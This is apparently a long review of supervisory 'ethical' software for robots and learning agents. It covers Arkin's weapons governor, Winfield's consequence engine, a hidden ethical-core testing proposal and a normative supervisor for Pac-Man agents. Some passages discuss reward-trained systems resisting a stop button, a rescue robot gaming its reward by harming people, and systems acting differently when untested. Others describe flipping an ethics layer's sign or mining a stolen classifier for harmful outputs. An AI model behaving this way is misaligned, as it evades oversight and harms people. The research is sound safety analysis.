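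The researchers invented the weapon figures. They gave the GBU-12 a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, with damage to buildings within 500 feet and civilian casualties within 2,000 feet. The Hellfire had a 20% chance, with civilian casualties within only 20 feet. On these figures, a Hellfire might well have spared the taxi. But the published procedure would never have compared the two, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release point and minimises harm only for that weapon. Someone has to decide whether raising the chance of success from 20% to 90% is worth a probable civilian death, but here the outcome depends on the order of the search.

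That fits poorly with the principle that Arkin and his co-authors adopted from the philosopher Michael Walzer and call double intention. It requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, not just to avoid intending them. Comparing all the weapons before choosing one would come closer to meeting this requirement.

Both scenarios were demonstrations in which the drone identified the enemy correctly. The researchers did not measure how often the governor would allow an unlawful strike or block a lawful one.

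### Two keys and an override

Changing a constraint that comes from the laws of war requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement are easier to change because they differ between missions, so a separate program, the responsibility advisor, makes the operator review them before each mission. It checks the operator's authorisation and training date, then displays each obligation in ordinary language, followed by any prohibition that has changed since the training. The operator accepts each item in turn and types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

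People can also reverse the governor's decision during a mission. The design of Arkin and colleagues combines the two settings as follows:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | Off | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | On | Cannot fire |

One person can stop a strike immediately, but forcing a strike requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. They must first read and acknowledge each prohibition they would break. The software then sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

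The override in the table reverses the governor's setting rather than replacing it, so leaving it on is dangerous. If an operator used it to stop a strike and left it on, the next strike that the governor blocked would go ahead, unless the software first cleared the override or asked for the second key. A separate switch that always meant "do not fire" would remove the problem.

Arkin and colleagues consider not giving people the power to force a strike, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". This would prevent people from overruling the governor when it correctly refuses to fire, but the governor could still approve a strike on a target the robot had misidentified.

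### The standard it has to meet

Arkin compares the governed robot mainly with human soldiers. As Schieman explains, Arkin cites an army survey that found troubling attitudes towards Iraqi civilians among soldiers who had served in Iraq, and argues that robots need only behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. He also thinks robots could be better than soldiers at protecting civilians. A soldier who kills civilians may plead self-defence, but a robot has no life to protect, so its designers can and should design it to put civilians' safety above its own survival.

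The governor applies stricter rules than the controller it supervises. Its decisions are also easier to explain than the controller's need to be, because it reports the constraint behind each suppression. This makes it more accountable, at least to the people operating it. Assurance is weaker. The rules can be inspected, and the kind of mathematical proof engineers use for simple safety guards could perhaps show that the software applies them as written, but neither would show that the governor's evidence is true.

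Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will eventually be able to tell fighters from civilians accurately. They admit that in most situations this was beyond the state of the art, but they expect better sensors and faster processing to let robots outperform humans. The governor relies on the same perception as the controller, so it has little independent ability to catch a misidentification. Outside intelligence could help, but only if it contradicts the misidentification.

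Suppose the robot identifies a civilian bus and two vans as an enemy convoy with 95% certainty, and its commanders require 90%. The obligation to attack convoys then applies, and no prohibition does. The damage estimate is also wrong, because the estimator counts the passengers as enemy soldiers. The controller and the governor therefore make the same mistake, and writing the rules more carefully would not prevent it.

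Arkin has claimed less for the prototype than its critics sometimes suggest. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that it was a proof of concept, not intended for use in the field, and did not attempt to cover all the laws of war. He would use such systems only in narrow situations within high-intensity wars between states, not in modern counter-insurgency operations. By that standard, the funeral scenario, which involved the Taliban, is a poor example of where to use the governor.

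### Matthias and the steam engine

The philosopher Andreas Matthias rejects armed robots with built-in morals in *Is the Concept of an Ethical Governor Philosophically Sound?*, and his objection begins with the name. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) argues that the steam-engine metaphor hides a clash of interests. A factory owner who fits Watt's governor wants the engine to run at a steady speed, and the device provides this, but an army wants to win, and an ethical governor that works properly will sometimes block a strike that would help it do so.

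Matthias develops the point in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"), an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012). He doubts that any military would program impartial rules into its own weapons, because such rules would occasionally favour the enemy. He wants independent third parties to build the moral software and the whole program to be open to the public. He notes that even the enemy has an interest in knowing how the robot will treat the enemy's people.

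This is his strongest objection, and the two-key rule does not answer it. The rule protects against one reckless officer violating the laws of war, but both keyholders belong to the same army, which also writes the rules of engagement and rates the targets. Sending records of overrides to international authorities would help, but the governor's ordinary approvals would not produce such records.

Matthias also argues that the metaphor treats morality as a negative feedback loop, in which a device measures how far an action departs from the ethical one and corrects it. This describes another part of Arkin's design, the ethical adaptor, better than it describes the governor, which permits or blocks a strike beforehand. After a strike, the adaptor compares the harm caused with the estimate and adds any excess to a running total called guilt, though Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels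 nothing. As the total rises, the software disables the most destructive weapons first, and at a set maximum it disables them all until people have reviewed the mission.

In one simulation, a bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building after the governor predicted no harm. The deaths add 2 points, exceeding the casualty limit adds 50, and exceeding the limit on damage to buildings adds 25. The sum is multiplied by 0.75 for the importance of the mission, which gives 57.75 against a maximum of 100. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily, but the weights illustrate Matthias's worry about partiality. The death of one friendly soldier has infinite weight and would disarm the robot at once, while a civilian death within the permitted number adds 0.75 points after the mission factor is applied.

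His third complaint is that the governor leaves out conscience and dissent. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)* calls the project's aim "an artificial conscience", but a conscience can object to the rules themselves. Matthias points to people in the Third Reich who saved lives by refusing orders, and argues that programmable robots would have obeyed. Arkin and colleagues reply to the general worry that a robot must refuse an unethical order, but it can refuse only if a constraint forbids the act, and a criminal government could delete the constraint. Arkin's evidence about soldiers in Iraq concerns how armies ordinarily behave and does not address the danger from the people who write the rules.

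Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing laws, orders and morals, and cites the Kosovo rules of engagement quoted in Arkin's 2009 book. One rule protects civilian objects from attack, while another makes any enemy aircraft over enemy territory a legitimate target, which Matthias takes to include airliners. The governor can resolve this contradiction if programmers enter the first rule as a prohibition, which overrides any obligation to shoot, and if the robot recognises the aircraft as civilian. Someone still has to make the moral choice of which rules become prohibitions.

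### Responsibility for a robot's mistake

Matthias had argued earlier that a machine that learns as it operates creates a "responsibility gap", because its operator cannot predict what it will do and so cannot fairly be blamed. Arkin and colleagues answer that the governor does not learn in this way. Its rules are explicit and change only between missions, and the operator sees every change. Their answer is good for the rules but less convincing for a modern robot's perception, which would probably depend on a trained neural network that no operator could interpret.

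The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could justly answer for a war crime that one committed. Arkin's group designed the responsibility advisor partly in reply. Making an operator type her name establishes whom to blame, but it does not make the blame fair if the robot then errs in a way she could not have foreseen. In a later article, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow reaches a provisional conclusion closer to Arkin's limits. He finds that using such weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but that the standard criticisms do not rule out every constrained use. He and Arkin still differ over cities, since Arkin suggested clearing buildings as a suitable task.

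Asaro (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, argues that more ethical robots would not make wars more ethical, because there is always a prior question of whether the war itself is just. No improvement to the governor could meet this objection, because the governor checks only how the robot fights the war.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin later adapted the design for health care. Parkinson's disease often weakens patients' control of their facial muscles, which makes it harder for caregivers to see how they feel, and the relationship may deteriorate. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin propose a robot that watches over both people and protects their dignity. It keeps the governor's basic structure but replaces the laws of war with rules based on occupational-therapy guides. Because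 it judges people, it is not an ethical supervisor in the sense used here.

Doing nothing is also no longer the safe default. An armed robot that does nothing kills no one, but a robot that stays silent while a patient does something dangerous has failed at its job. The new governor therefore starts an action when someone breaks a rule, whereas the military one could only permit, alter or stop an action the controller proposed.

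The researchers put the program on Nao, a small humanoid robot, and recorded four videos in which people acted out problems. Under the rules, the patient had to stay in the therapy session and follow safety requirements, and was not allowed to have angry outbursts or withdraw. Shim explains in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the team then showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about the robot's behaviour. According to *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), participants considered the safety intervention the most appropriate and essential. The same review notes that the robot addressed only the patient, never the caregiver, and that all four rules concerned the patient's conduct.

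IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers* reported that, after the interviews, the team planned to use gentler wording, such as "let's calm down", and to detect emotions more accurately with physiological data. The study measured viewers' opinions of acted scenes, not how often the robot would intervene wrongly. Arkin told Weng in February 2017 that the team had not yet tested the robot with Parkinson's patients, and that the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was at risk.

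## Robots that simulate consequences before they act

Arkin's military governor could treat doing nothing as safe, but that default is wrong when a robot could prevent an accident. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a supervisor for this case called a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, simulates how each available action, including standing still, would affect the robot and anyone nearby, and scores each one.

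### The hole in the ground

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole without noticing it, and a nearby robot has four possible actions. The engine simulates each action and scores its danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |
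| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls into the hole |

Under the ethical rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot goes ahead right, which scores 4. If the person were far from the hole and all four scores were 0, the robot could turn left or stand still.

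Under this rule, the robot's own safety counts only when none of its actions makes a difference to the person. The robot would drive into the hole (10 for itself) to reduce the person's danger from 4 to 3. In a talk published online, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) also describes ahead right as the action with the lowest combined score, 8 against 10 or 20 for the others. Both descriptions lead to the same action in this table, but a robot that minimised the combined score would not destroy itself to reduce the person's danger by one point.

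### Three trials

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled research robot. A second e-puck, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square, and a motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions. Every half second, the engine started again from the latest positions. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half second it could simulate about 30 possible actions for ten seconds each. Each action consisted of driving to a different point on a grid.

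In the first trial, the robot was alone, and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. It avoided the hole in every run. In the second trial, the stand-in headed for the hole. In every run, the robot left its route and drove close enough to trigger the stand-in's obstacle avoidance, which turned the stand-in away from the hole.

The third trial added another stand-in, and both headed for the hole from the same distance. The robot rescued both in three of the 33 runs (9%), only one in 16 and neither in 14. It therefore rescued at least one in about 58% of runs.

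Winfield attributes the dithering he saw in many of these runs to the engine's half-second cycle. The engine chooses again each cycle with no memory of its last choice, so the robot can set off towards one stand-in, turn towards the other and reach neither. The stand-ins never started at exactly the same place or moment. This noise helped because it sometimes let the engine detect danger to one of them first, and the robot then set off in time to save it. If enough time remained, it saved the other as well.

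The lack of memory also helps by making the engine predict afresh each time. The engine assumes that a stand-in will keep moving in a straight line, and new predictions correct the resulting errors as the robot gets closer. A fix for dithering would have to keep these fresh predictions while holding the robot to its choice. Winfield and colleagues deliberately added no rule for choosing between the two stand-ins, because they thought such a rule needed an ethical basis, not an engineering one. They are right about a rule that favours, say, a child over an adult. But when two people are in equal danger, a robot could treat them equally by choosing at random and sticking to the result. In the experiment, this would probably have saved at least one stand-in in more than 19 of the 33 runs.

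Some critics say that robots like this are "safety plus" machines, with nothing ethical about them. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, reply that good intentions make an act ethical, and that the robot embodies its designers' good intentions. By that argument, a railing around the hole would be ethical too. They also quote a moral philosopher's more modest claim that the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences, even if it cannot choose the right action all things considered. They add that such robots are in no sense better than humans at moral reasoning. The engine surpasses the controller it supervises in its ability to predict, but its ethics consist of a two-part rule that its designers wrote.

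### A separate ethical layer

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) turned the engine into a general design called the ethical layer, which engineers could add to an existing controller. One module generates possible actions and a second predicts their outcomes. A third scores the outcomes against ethical rules and can prohibit an action or force one. A fourth, which they did not build, would explain the robot's choices to people.

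They give five reasons for keeping the layer separate:

- Engineers can use one standard design on many kinds of robot.
- The layer checks behaviour just before the robot carries it out, so it acts as a fail-safe.
- Reviewers can examine the layer, and perhaps formally verify it, without examining the controller.
- Owners can install different ethics for different settings.
- The layer has all the data behind its decisions, so it can report on them after a failure.

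To test the design, they used two Nao humanoids, one of them standing in for a person, and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The layer scores an outcome for the person and for the robot by the final distance *d*, in metres, between each of them and a dangerous spot:

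*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the spot itself and 0.92 half a metre away. If the person's score is above 0.75 and the person has given no order, the layer adds the two scores. Otherwise it uses only the person's score. It overrides the robot's current goal only when the scores of the best and worst actions differ by more than 0.2.

In four experiments the robot followed the laws in the right order. Without a command, it turned away from a dangerous spot that the researchers had set as its goal. When the person commanded it to go there, it went, because its own score no longer counted and so every action scored the same. When the person walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way, even if this delayed carrying out a command.

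Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second person, so that two people were walking towards different dangers. The robot went to the slower one, although a sensible rescuer would stop the faster one first and then try to reach the other. The layer selected the single action with the best total score and could not plan two rescues in a row. Its designers had not foreseen this result, but the layer had applied their rules exactly as written. A supervisor can therefore work as specified and still make a choice that its designers consider unethical.

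### One changed line

In a later experiment, described in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) deliberately made a robot behave badly. They had two Nao robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for the human player and walked to one of two buttons, while only the other robot, its assistant, had information about which button was correct. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either, and its software was written on the assumption that the player would go wherever it pointed.

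The researchers changed only the line of code that turns the predicted outcomes into a single score. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* gives the three formulas, in which *h* stands for the human player and *e* for the assistant:

| Assistant | Score | If the player heads for the correct button | If the player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
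| Ethical | *q* = *q*ₕ | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*ₑ | Goes to the correct button and blocks the player | Goes to the correct button |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*ₕ | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive assistant uses the same predictions as the ethical one but picks the outcome that is worst for the player, even though it gains nothing from the player's loss. Adding a minus sign is therefore enough to make a helpful assistant harmful. A better model of people's wishes and weaknesses would make the ethical assistant more helpful and the aggressive one more dangerous.

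Vanderelst and Winfield consider who might make such a change. A manufacturer could do it to exploit customers, probably more subtly than in the experiment. They compare this with Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. A user or technician could choose a harmful setting, by mistake or on purpose, so they recommend giving robots no adjustable ethics settings. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument that the ethical layer is useful partly because it can be adapted to different users. They worry most about a hacker altering the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars.

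Encryption or a requirement that the robot confirm its rules with a secure server would help, but a determined attacker could steal the keys. If the server rejected the rules, the robot would shut down in the 2016 version of the paper but keep working without its ethical layer in the 2018 version. The later choice removes a possibly corrupted supervisor but leaves the controller unsupervised, so it makes sense only if the controller is reasonably safe by itself.

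Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Winfield acknowledges in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that he had previously thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Supervisors that do not predict what people want

The inversion worked because the ethical layer could both predict what would help a person and start actions of its own. Many supervisors do neither. If someone reversed the verdicts of Arkin's governor, it would approve the attack on the funeral, but it would not initiate attacks itself. It would be like a circuit breaker jammed shut, which leaves a house about as safe as one with no breaker.

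Reversing a chatbot's classifier would block almost every harmless answer, and users would notice within minutes. A less obvious change, such as a higher threshold for blocking or an exemption for one topic, would be more dangerous because harmful answers would get through while the operator still believed the classifier was stopping them. For a supervisor that can only block, the main danger is usually the harm that the supervised system would do without it, made worse by false confidence. However, someone who obtained a copy of the classifier could generate thousands of answers and keep those it rated most harmful, using its information about harm much as the aggressive assistant used its information about the game.

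Leaving out explicit ethics probably does not remove the danger either. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot without an ethical layer is much harder to turn into a weapon, because the layer concentrates control of the robot's behaviour in a few rules. But even without such a layer, a driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them. If its software assigns a penalty to each possible collision, an attacker could reverse the sign of that penalty too. Any component that predicts harm to people and can steer the machine needs strong protection against tampering, whether or not its makers call it ethical.

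### Proving what the robot will choose

To address the unforeseen choice of the slower person, Vanderelst and Winfield proposed formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a program against a precise statement of what it should do. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) had already applied this approach to the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, because nobody could otherwise be certain that it took the most ethical option. In *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) redesigned the ethical layer to make its decisions easier to verify. They argue that systems able to damage important ethical values need stronger assurance and should meet the high standards of validation that engineers apply to safety-critical systems.

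The earlier layer reduced each action to one number. People find such numbers hard to interpret, and they can take too many values for a program to check them all. The new layer compares actions in pairs, using an ordered series of tests:

1. Which action keeps the person further from danger?
2. Which brings the robot closer to its objective, such as a place where someone has ordered it to go?
3. Which keeps the robot further from danger?
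4. If the person is close to danger, which requires less walking? If not, which gets the robot to the meeting point with more time to spare?

A later test matters only when the earlier ones produce a tie. Each of the first three tests has a threshold beyond which all results count as equally good, so actions with different results can tie. In the experiments, the threshold for the person was 1.5 metres from danger, so an action that left the person 1.6 metres away tied with one that left the person 3 metres away, and the second test decided between them. If every action the controller suggests would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the person.

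Bremner and colleagues checked the decision module with a model checker, a program that tests whether a stated property holds for every combination of inputs the module could receive. One such property might be that the module never selects an action that puts the person in danger. They report that the module satisfied properties expressing Asimov's three laws, and that theirs was the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) deposited the verification files in a University of Liverpool data catalogue, which should make the check easier to repeat.

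As with Arkin's governor, a proof about the rules does not guarantee that the evidence is accurate, so a verified module can still send the robot the wrong way if the tracking system misplaces the hole. The model checker also examined a model translated from the module's Python code rather than the code itself. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a checker that works on Python directly. They also acknowledge that the thresholds partly determine the robot's ethics. For instance, a high threshold for danger to the robot makes it more inclined to protect itself.

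Ties are another weakness. If two actions tied on every test, neither would count as best, and the selection rule would not apply. There would also be no best action if the module ranked action 1 above action 2, action 2 above action 3 and action 3 above action 1. A supplement by Bremner and colleagues gives informal proofs that the comparisons cannot form such a cycle, but the proofs assume that no two actions have exactly the same distance or time value. The e-puck robot faced a near tie when two stand-ins approached the hole together.

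A model checker can test only the properties that someone has specified. It would have exposed the preference for the slower person only if Vanderelst and Winfield had specified that the faster one should come first, and they had not expected the problem. It is better suited to catching the changed line of code, because a module that maximised danger to people would fail a check against the first law, provided that someone checked the version running on the robot. For failures that model checking does not catch, the new layer includes an "ethical black box", which records the options, their scores and the rule that decided between them, so that investigators can reconstruct each choice.

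### Testing a copy of the system

Verification of this kind requires rules that someone can read. Many systems that learn from experience have no such rules, and a common proposal for these systems is an emergency stop, or "big red button". But a system trained by rewards may learn to prevent people from pressing the button, because being stopped reduces its reward. Several researchers have proposed ways to prevent this. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, accept for the sake of argument that these solutions work, but object that the proposals do not explain how anyone would know when to press the button. If people wait for visible misbehaviour, the harm may already have happened.

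They propose an "ethical core" that repeatedly tests the system while it works. The core runs underneath the system's operating software, where the system cannot inspect or alter it, and needs no knowledge of the system's internal workings. A test would proceed as follows:

1. At a random time, the core adjusts a simulated world until it produces the same sensor readings as the real one.
2. It copies the system and runs the copy in the simulation, while the original continues its work.
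3. It gives the copy a familiar kind of task with an ethical problem built in, for which the core already has an acceptable answer.
4. If the copy passes, the core shuts the copy down. If it fails, the core stops both the copy and the original, and a simple program brings the physical machine to a state in which it is safe to switch off.

The consequence engine simulates the world to judge an action, while the core simulates it to judge the system itself. Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a robot that searches for wounded people after an earthquake and earns credit for each one it reports. It might learn that it can earn more by wounding healthy people and then reporting them. An operator with a red button might discover this only after someone was injured. The core could discover it when the copy of the robot attacked a healthy bystander in simulation, but only if the scenario included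 one.

The core also needs less ability than the system it tests, because it writes each problem together with its answer. Arnold and Scheutz claim that creating such problems is computationally easy but solving them is hard, however intelligent the system, so a system is very unlikely to be able to fake the right answers. This does not rule out the most worrying case, in which a system is good enough at ethical reasoning to solve the problems but acts differently whenever it judges that nobody is testing it. The core would therefore depend mainly on a simulation that the system cannot tell from reality. To explain why the core has to stay hidden, Arnold and Scheutz cite Volkswagen, whose engineers beat emissions tests by making the cars detect test conditions.

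Arnold and Scheutz concede that passing a test does not guarantee good behaviour, and they would prefer verification wherever a system's design allows it. The core is only a proposal. A system that changed for the worse just after a test would remain in use until the next one, so an operator would have to weigh that delay against the extra simulations that more frequent testing would require. Some harms would take too long to appear in a short scenario. Arnold and Scheutz mention a way of allocating resources that looks fair on a small scale but eventually causes severe shortages, and they do not yet have a way to detect it.

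## A logic-based supervisor for learning agents

Arnold and Scheutz proposed their hidden core because many learning systems contain no rules that a person can read. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues at TU Wien in Vienna and the Australian research agency CSIRO instead put readable rules in a separate program beside an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward or penalty after each one. Over many trials, it learns to estimate how much total reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. Its policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate.

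The normative supervisor removes forbidden actions before the trained policy selects one, and it leaves the policy itself unchanged. A developer could instead penalize unethical actions during training, but this does not guarantee good behaviour, and the developer must retrain the agent whenever the norms change.

### One move in Pac-Man

The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander around. Each pellet earns 10 points, clearing the maze earns 500, and each step loses 1. The game ends if a ghost catches Pac-Man, but a "power pellet" temporarily makes the ghosts scared, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The supervisor enforced a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts, so the agent could not simply maximise its score.

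Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two squares to the north, in row 5. The supervisor handles the next move as follows:

1. The agent sends it the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves.
2. A translator turns this information into logical facts and adds the relevant norms. The agent has moves such as "north" but no move called "eat", so the norms include definitions. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and is one square away from the square that Pac-Man would enter.
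3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives what is obligatory and what is forbidden. Here it derives that Pac-Man must not move north. Any move that is neither obligatory nor forbidden is permitted.
4. The supervisor removes "north" from the list, and the agent picks the remaining move with the highest estimate.

The definition is deliberately cautious. The supervisor treats any move that could lead to eating the ghost as a violation, even though the ghost moves at random and might go elsewhere.

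### Rules, exceptions and priorities

SPINdle uses defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a traffic code that forbids cars to proceed at a red light but lets them turn right if it is safe. Suppose the code also requires drivers to proceed when a police officer waves them on:

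- *r*₁: red light ⇒ must not proceed
- *r*₂: red light, turning right, safe ⇝ may proceed
- *r*₃: officer waves the car on ⇒ must proceed
- priority: *r*₃ > *r*₁

The arrow ⇒ marks a rule that holds unless something defeats it. The arrow ⇝ marks a defeater, which can block another rule's conclusion but cannot create an obligation. At a red light, *r*₁ normally applies and the car must wait. If a right turn is safe, *r*₂ blocks *r*₁, so the car may turn or wait. If an officer waves the car on, *r*₃ has priority over the conflicting *r*₁, so the car must go.

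In general, the prover accepts an obligation if an applicable rule supports it and every rule against it either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. Arkin's governor had a single fixed ranking, in which any prohibition overrode any obligation. With this supervisor, whoever writes the norms can rank each conflicting pair separately.

### When every move breaks a rule

Some duties arise only when someone breaks another duty. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations. In the standard example, the "gentle murder", Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Similarly, a driver must not hit a parked car, but if she does, she must leave a phone number.

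A supervisor needs such duties when every available action is forbidden. In that case, the normative supervisor considers each action in turn, assumes that the agent must take it, and runs the prover again to see which rules this assumption defeats. Each action then gets a score:

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor selects the action with the highest score, and if several tie, the agent's policy chooses among them. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea to Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian scholar who, when commands in the Vedas conflicted, preferred the one that conflicted with the fewest others.

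To demonstrate a contrary-to-duty obligation, they added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They applied the rule to a recorded position with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the northwest. Moving east, moving west and stopping could all lead to eating a ghost. With the new rule, moving east or west broke two rules and stopping broke one, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

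Counting broken rules works in this game because it has so few rules, but it would be dangerous in a car. If the brakes failed, hitting a pedestrian might break one rule, while swerving onto an empty pavement might break two, by crossing a solid line and leaving the road. A supervisor that only counted violations would have the car hit the pedestrian. The priorities in the logic would not prevent this, because they settle conflicts between rules and don't measure how bad each violation is. Neufeld and colleagues chose this score for Pac-Man, and a supervisor for a car would need one that weighs the harm.

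### A thousand games

The 2022 journal paper reports batches of 1,000 games with two trained policies. The "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ghosts, while the "safe" policy could not tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones and avoided both.

| Policy | What the supervisor forbade | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No supervisor | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
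| Safe | Eating ghosts | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| Hungry | No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry | Eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Hungry | Eating blue ghosts only | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Hungry | Eating ghosts or entering power-pellet squares | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

Under the ban on eating ghosts, the hungry agent ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 1,740 without the ban, and it won almost as often. The 2021 paper reported full compliance for the same combination, but over only 100 games and with a less trained agent. The longer run shows that 100 games were too few to establish full compliance.

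According to the supervisor's logs, almost every violation happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. The one exception in 2,000 games happened in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. Neufeld and colleagues proved that these are the only two kinds of position in which vegan Pac-Man has no permitted move. The supervisor could not prevent these violations because it checks only the next move, and entering the corridor had broken no rule.

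The logs also contained a violation that the proof does not cover. If Pac-Man and an ordinary ghost enter a power pellet's square together, the game makes the ghost scared before it determines who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. The ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so the supervisor allows it. The researchers added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from such squares when a ghost was near, and Pac-Man then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games under the blue-ghost ban. But a better-trained agent ate none in 1,000 games without the extra rule, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

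Forbidding Pac-Man from entering squares with power pellets eliminated violations but made it play very badly. Its policy did not account for the ban and kept ranking the blocked route first. The second-best move was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost caught it. Banning whole regions around the power pellets also put ordinary food out of reach, and Pac-Man lost every game.

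In another variant, Pac-Man was free to eat the remaining ghosts once it had eaten one. It broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards led the agent into more positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. This is plausible, but the difference between 55 violations and the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain ban could be due to chance.

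### Punishment during training

Filtering moves cannot teach an agent to avoid entering the corridor. Neufeld compares this filtering to telling a self-driving car that a road is private only when the car reaches it. The car must then turn back, whereas with earlier notice it would have taken another route.

Neufeld therefore also used the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever the prover shows that its action was forbidden. The agent learns separate estimates of its future score and its future penalties. It then either adds the two, with a weight on the penalties, or chooses the action with the highest expected score from those with the lowest expected penalty.

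Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as ethical. Doubling every penalty doubles every policy's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. With the weighted sum, however, the developer must still choose a weight large enough for the penalties to outweigh the points from eating ghosts.

Neufeld tested both uses of the supervisor in a small maze of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost, and in the original maze with two ghosts. The table gives results over 1,000 games. Where the agent was trained with penalties, the results are for the weighted sum.

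| When the supervisor was used | Small maze: games won | Small maze: ghosts per game | Large maze: games won | Large maze: ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68.5% | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1.669 |
| During training | 82.0% | 0.142 | 91.9% | 0.034 |
| At run time | 46.6% | 0 | 91.1% | 0.043 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 | 90.4% | 0.021 |

In the small maze, filtering alone stopped all violations but cut the average score from 442 to 25. Penalties alone preserved the score but left about one-sixth of the violations. Using both gave the highest score, 448, and Pac-Man ate only one ghost, in the power-pellet accident described above. In the large maze, Pac-Man ate slightly fewer ghosts with penalties alone than with filtering alone, a difference of only nine in 1,000 games. Using both roughly halved the number eaten with filtering alone.

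Ranking penalties strictly above score produced the same behaviour as the weighted sum in the small maze but failed in the large one. There, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not break the rule.

Run-time filtering adapts better than training with penalties when the norms change. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the filtered agent ate an average of 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent trained with penalties kept avoiding both colours because its description of the maze did not distinguish between them. After Neufeld changed the description and retrained the agent, it ate blue ghosts freely but also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

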